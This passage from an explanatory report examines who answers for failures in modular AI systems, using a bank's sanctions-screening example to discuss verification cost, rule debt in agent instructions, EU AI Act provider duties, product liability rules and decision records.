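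According to Hydari and Muzaffar, whether the accountability boundary can also move depends on verification cost and transferability. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible enough to act on. Transferability is how far a contract, professional rule or operating arrangement can shift responsibility to another organisation.

| Verification cost | Responsibility | Arrangement | Their example |
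| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Can move | Component: buy the output as a service | Copying fields from standard documents |
| High, or responsibility can't move | Stays | Integrated: keep evidence, review and sign-off in one organisation | The conclusion of a financial audit |
| Differs between parts of the job | Differs | Dual-track: buy the easy parts and keep the core | Scoring a supplier's risk, then approving the supplier |

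An integrated arrangement can still use outside software if the responsible organisation controls the records and the final judgement. The arrangement can also change. If a supplier offers certification, a warranty or insurance, a customer may be able to buy an output even if it would be expensive to check. Hydari and Muzaffar cite automated investment advice, which operated under the existing rules for investment advisers while US regulators clarified what they expected of it. A serious failure can return a job to an integrated arrangement.

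In the bank's check, the theory suggests a dual-track arrangement.

| Job | Cost of checking | Can responsibility move? | Arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the registration number | Low, because a program can look it up | Yes, if the supplier guarantees its accuracy | Component |
| Score names against sanctions lists | Low for one score | Partly, since the supplier can guarantee that its lists are current | Component, but the bank sets the threshold |
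| List every large owner | High, because someone has to reread the papers | No | Integrated, even if an outside model reads the papers |
| Accept or refuse the customer | High | No | Integrated |

The law can assign some responsibilities directly. For example, an EU anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027 forbids banks from outsourcing the decision to take on a customer.

The screening score reveals a weakness in the theory. Hydari and Muzaffar say that a customer can verify a risk score by comparing the inputs with the output. At the bank, that comparison would show no error, because the tool scored "Evdokimov" correctly. The error came from a threshold that suited the old model's spelling. How hard an output is to verify therefore depends partly on how the components fit together, and anyone who rates the jobs one at a time can underestimate the difficulty.

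Nobody has tested the theory. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate it with six examples, which they chose and rated themselves and describe as explanations of their reasoning, not evidence. They also suggest measurements, such as the expert time needed to check an output and the limits on liability in contracts. A fair test would take these measurements first and then see whether companies had chosen the arrangements the theory predicts.

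### Rule debt

Hydari and Muzaffar also describe rule debt, a burden that can build up when a company buys a job as a component but stays responsible for it. Rule debt accumulates when an organisation's decision rules move out of its managed software and into agents' instructions, where nobody keeps track of them. Someone eventually has to find each rule, give it an owner, test it and compare it with official policy.

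For example, a bank employee might find the model's summaries too long and add an instruction to leave out owners that are investment funds, even though the bank's policy is to list every owner with at least 25 per cent. The instruction works well for months, until an applicant turns out to be owned by a fund that a sanctioned person controls. By then the employee may have left, and the bank's policy documents do not mention the exception.

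The bank can limit the debt by treating such an instruction as a policy. It would keep a register of each rule's wording, its owner, the policy it carries out, the date of every change and the test files that show its effect. Programmers have managed code this way for decades, so the register need not cost much. How much rule debt companies have is unknown, but Mason found rules of this kind, contradictory and repeated, in coding agents' instructions.

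### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns most duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Providers of high-risk systems have the most duties, including risk management, documentation and a formal assessment before the system goes into use.

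A bank that assembles a system from bought parts and uses it under its own name is normally both its provider and its deployer. A system that checks companies is probably not high-risk, but one that decides whether individuals are creditworthy is. The supply-chain rules would therefore matter most if the bank bought a system to score individual loan applicants.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made.

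| Action | Example with loan scoring |
| --- | --- |
| Puts its own name on the system | The bank sells the bought system to smaller banks under its own brand |
| Makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk | The bank replaces the model inside, and the system no longer meets the accuracy that the provider documented |
| Changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk | The bank uses a general chat assistant to rank loan applicants |

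Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that expects customers to replace the model can therefore include such replacements in the assessment. Article 25 doesn't address cases where the model's supplier changes the model but keeps its name, without any decision by the bank or the system's provider.

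When another company becomes the provider of an AI system, the original one stops being its provider but must help its successor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a chat assistant could do this with one sentence in its terms, and would then owe no help to a bank that turned the assistant into a high-risk system anyway.

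The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a part of it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the parts the rule names. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open-source. These agreements resemble the interface contracts described earlier, though the Act doesn't require them to state an error rate or what a score means.

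A company that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by training it further on its own files, may become the provider of a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the main test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it does, the company becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification. For an original that took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. A bank that trained the model further on old customer files might use 10²⁰, which is 200,000 times below the limit. That training could still change how the model spells names, so the test is a poor guide to the effect on systems that use the model.

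### When the duties apply

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and they took effect in late July. They delay the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties of providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. National authorities gained enforcement powers the same month, but enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

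A high-risk system that goes into use before the Act's rules for it take effect is covered only if someone later changes its design significantly. This gives a bank with an old loan-scoring system a reason not to improve it, because if replacing one poor module counts as a significant change, the bank has to make the whole system comply.

### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits about AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

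Under the Directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from the manufacturer of a defective product or from the maker of the defective component that caused the problem. The component's maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in the manufacturer's instructions. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as if it had made it. These rules suit modular products because the victim doesn't have to work out which part failed. However, the Directive covers only private individuals, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data. If the bank wrongly refused a company an account, the company would have to rely on other law.

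California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone along the supply chain, but it creates no new claims, and a defendant can still argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

| Regime | Who answers | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the provider, with separate duties for deployers and suppliers | Regulators |
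| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer and the maker of a defective component, each for the full amount | Injured individuals |
| California's law | Whoever is liable under existing law, without the excuse that the AI acted alone | Anyone who sues |

### Records that follow the components

All these rules depend on whether someone can find out what happened. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. It became well known after December 2021, when security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a great many programs. Firms that had such a list could look up which of their products contained Log4j, while other firms had to search for it. For an AI system, the list can also include the models and the data used to build them.

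A bill of materials describes the system at one moment, so the bank also needs logs of changes and decisions. If the bank accepted the shipping company before writing its interface contracts, an investigator might find the following.

| Record | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Bill of materials | A new model version went into use on 3 February |
| Log of messages | On 9 March the screening tool received "Evdokimov" and gave the entry "Yevdokimov" a score of 78 |
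| Decision log | The threshold was 80, so the file carried no warning |
| Sign-off | The reviewer approved the file after four minutes |

Together, these records make the cause fairly easy to find, but none would do so alone. A bill of materials lists the model and the screening tool but not the dependency between them. Even with all the records, the investigator has to notice that the spelling matters.

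*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes records that let someone repeat a decision from records that let someone judge it. In one example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, passes because the limit is 0.75, and later proves fraudulent. The score and the limit are enough to repeat the decision. To judge it, an investigator also needs to know why the limit was 0.75 and whether it suited that type of payment. Similarly, when a reviewer signs off, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the reviewer thought about the file or just clicked to approve it.

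Solozobov proposes six groups of facts that every decision record should contain, including the decision's context, its logic and any human override. Solozobov estimates that a system of fixed rules can fill in five of the six, while a system of AI agents can fill in none. These ratings are based on reasoning about types of system rather than on real logs, and zero seems too pessimistic for a check like the bank's, in which ordinary software carries the messages. The bank's log would still miss whatever happens at its suppliers. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a model's supply chain can add its own instructions to the model and see only those. If the model's maker or cloud host changed its instructions, the bank might notice different summaries but wouldn't find the reason in its records. The bank also can't normally verify that a supplier used the model version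 it named.

### Should each supplier answer for its part?

The best reason to hold each supplier responsible is that it knows its part and can fix it. The bank can't look inside the language model, but the model's maker can correct a fault once for thousands of customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the organisation regulators hold responsible may not know about a risk, because suppliers keep information secret for commercial reasons, because they sometimes don't know about the risk themselves, or because it arises only when parts from different suppliers interact. In these cases, making one organisation responsible for everything punishes it for things it could neither see nor control.

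The interaction between parts is also the best reason to make one party responsible for the whole system. Spera proved that two agents can be safe separately and unsafe together, so a customer can be harmed even when every supplier has done its job properly. In the shipping company's case, the model spelled the name correctly, the tool scored it correctly, and the deciding component applied its threshold. Only the bank chose the combination and could test it. An injured person also needs a single place to complain, without having to find out how many companies were involved.

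An invented example shows what can go wrong with either rule alone. Suppose 500 banks use the same model. After an update, each has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a sanctioned customer that year, at a cost of €1 million, so the expected loss is €20,000 per bank. A bank can find the spelling change itself with tests that cost €30,000. The supplier could publish a list of the changed spellings for €100,000, and each bank could then remove the risk for €1,000.

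| Who bears the loss | What the supplier does | What each bank does | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank | Publishes nothing, because it loses nothing | Takes the risk, because the tests cost more than the expected loss | €10 million |
| The supplier | Publishes nothing, because the banks would ignore the list | Nothing, because it loses nothing | €10 million |
| The bank, unless the supplier failed to publish | Publishes the list | Converts the names | €0.6 million |

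A supplier with no legal liability might still publish the list to protect its reputation. The banks could also pay €200 each for it, although each would prefer the others to pay. But the cheapest solution can require work from both sides, and a rule that frees one side from liability may prevent it.

A combined rule therefore seems best for systems like the bank's. The bank would answer to its regulator and customers for the whole check, and could recover money from a supplier that broke a written guarantee or failed to announce a change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a similar approach, which would keep the main responsibility with the regulated user but also hold each supplier responsible according to its contribution, knowledge and control.

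A mid-sized bank will find it hard to recover the €30,000 it spends on testing after an unannounced model change. It has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, whose standard terms may limit liability to a few months' fees. The AI Act's written agreements help with information but don't override such limits. If no supplier will accept liability for unannounced changes, the bank has to count the test as part of the model's price when it compares suppliers.
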